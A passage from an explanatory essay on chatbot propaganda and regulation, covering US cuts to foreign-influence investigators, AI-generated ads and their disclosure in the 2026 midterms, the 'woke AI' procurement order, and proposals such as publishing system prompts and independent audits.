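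The federal government has since given up much of its ability to find such cases. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges under the registration law to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, stopped its work on election disinformation around the same time. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation in April, and in August the Director of National Intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

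The administration argued that these offices had helped to censor Americans. One complaint was that the State Department office's predecessor had funded the Global Disinformation Index, which also rated American news sites for advertisers and gave several conservative ones poor scores. The grant was for work abroad, but the sites' objection is understandable. The government could have banned such grants and kept the investigators. Without those investigators, the public depends more on what OpenAI and Anthropic choose to publish.

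### Surveillance, refusals and planted facts

EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive, so a company generally cannot use a model to infer them from people's posts without a specific legal ground. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for national security. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records federal agencies can keep of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but has an exception for authorised law enforcement work. An agency that uses a model to summarise protesters' posts will probably rely on that exception.

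Neither system can do much about a foreign police force. In 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers with using fake accounts to harass dissidents in the United States, but the officers were believed to be in China, out of reach of an American court. The alleged harassment resembles the "cyber special operations" in OpenAI's later report.

The usual remedy for false facts is a defamation suit, which helps only if the falsehood damages an identifiable person, as Grokipedia's false claim about Renée DiResta might. Nobody can sue for defamation over a false report that a Ukrainian village was captured. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's suit over an accusation ChatGPT had invented, partly because OpenAI warned users that answers could be wrong and the one person who saw the accusation had not believed it. The AI Act's ban on deceptive techniques is unlikely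 to help either, because it generally excludes incidental errors if the developer has warned users and taken precautions.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections were the first large test of American disclosure rules. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began counting advertisements that campaigns had made at least partly with AI:

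| Date of report | Advertisements | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 16 October | 220 | $137 million |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the third comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the final figure was $187 million, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

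The comparison with 2024 is less informative than it looks, because it implies that campaigns spent only about $62,000 on such advertisements that year, and because the Wesleyan group started this analysis only in 2026. The amounts also cover the cost of showing the advertisements, not of making them. They averaged about $620,000 each in October, so the spending came mostly from well-funded campaigns buying an audience.

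More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Not all of these videos broke a law. Some used AI only in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a fabricated monologue. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws. Many of those laws apply only for a set period before an election.

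The true share without a label may be even higher. The Wesleyan group found advertisements partly by searching for AI disclaimers and partly by looking for visual signs of AI, a method most likely to miss convincing fakes with no disclaimer.

Enforcement was slow where a law did apply. Oregon officials used a two-year-old disclosure law to investigate Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who had posted many AI videos during a congressional primary. He lost the primary in May, and OPB (2026) reported that the investigation was still open in July. A penalty after the vote may deter other candidates, but it comes too late to inform voters in that election. Lockwood said he was being censored, according to Hill (2026) in *First Look*.

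In Michigan, AI advertisements included obvious jokes about a candidate's name. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican legislator who co-sponsored the state's disclaimer law, told Michigan Public (2026) that the same people could have appeared in realistic and damaging fakes, and he credited the law with preventing that. He may be right, but campaigns might also have feared a backlash. Comparing similar races in states with and without such laws would better test his claim.

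### The "woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when asked for facts, and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay to have its model removed.

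The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask suppliers for a way to report biased answers and for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of how the model works. They may also ask for details about training, testing and system prompts, but should avoid demanding the model's parameters.

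The case for the order is that a government may choose what it buys. A tax office should not use a chatbot that treats citizens differently because of their politics, and researchers have found that current models treat equivalent political requests unequally. Companies can still sell any model to other customers. The order also lets a developer comply in part by disclosing its instructions, so officials don't have to approve every answer.

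The first objection to the order concerns its definition of bias. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and lists related ideas such as systemic racism, but it names no comparable idea from the right. A developer that wants federal contracts can guess which answers are likely to cause trouble, and it may change the model it sells to the public too, because maintaining separate models is expensive. A later president could keep the order's structure and substitute a different list of ideas.

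How officials apply the order is probably a better guide to its effects than its wording. In August 2025, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the budget office to bar Grok from federal use because of its record, which included praise of Hitler the month before. In September, the government agreed to offer Grok to all agencies for 42 cents each. The low price may help explain the decision, but a model with that history seems unlikely to have passed a strict test of neutrality. Still, there is little sign that the order has pushed other models to the right, since Brookings found that only Grok had shifted noticeably with the politics of Washington.

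Officials can also threaten companies directly, which is much harsher than a purchasing rule. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and he suggested that the rankings might be consumer fraud. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A company can sue over such pressure, but changing the chatbot's answer may cost less than a lawsuit.

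### A power to stop propaganda is a power to censor

Officials who can suppress propaganda must first decide what counts as propaganda, and governments are seldom impartial about criticism of themselves. Since March 2022, Russia has punished "false information" about its army with up to 15 years in prison, and it has used the law against people who described the killing of civilians in Ukraine. China's rules for chatbots combine a ban on subversion with ordinary safety requirements.

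Courts and elections make a government's power to remove "disinformation" from chatbots less dangerous in a democracy, but some danger remains. The EU banned RT's broadcasts in 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban that July on the narrow ground that RT was under Russian state control and was spreading propaganda for a war. A general power over chatbot "disinformation" would have no such obvious limit, and the winner of the next election would inherit it.

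Doing nothing also has drawbacks, because it lets the owner of a widely used chatbot decide its slant and lets foreign governments pose as local citizens. The most promising proposals therefore avoid having officials decide which political claims are true.

| Proposal | What it would help with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish system prompts | Sudden changes by an owner or employee | Does not reveal slants from training |
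| Give auditors and researchers access | Unequal answers and refusals | Somebody has to choose the auditors and the standard |
| Regulate conduct | Fake identities, hidden sponsors and paid networks | Hard to enforce abroad; may expose people who need anonymity |

Grok's history shows the limits of the first proposal. xAI was already publishing Grok's system prompt when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, but the company later blamed other instructions for the praise. A law would have to make companies publish every instruction that reaches the model and the date of each change. It could also make them publish government requests to alter answers, as several already do with requests to remove posts. This would help expose pressure like Bailey's.

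Auditors who are given access can find slants that come from training. The DSA will provide some of this access for ChatGPT from January 2027, while American researchers still depend largely on companies' goodwill. A government that appointed the auditors could turn them into censors, so it would be safer to let several independent groups run their own tests and publish their methods. These groups would not need power over the model, and readers and customers could decide what to do with the results.

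Rules about conduct are best suited to covert operations. The "Dark Clark" operators emailed schools while posing as Lima's education authority, which was wrong whatever the email was about. A court could establish the impersonation without taking a position on Ukraine. The same applies to selling a politician a thousand fake supporters.

A ban on all false names would go too far. Dissidents often need them. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. A narrower rule could exempt a single pseudonymous account and apply to anyone paid to run dozens of accounts while posing as different people.
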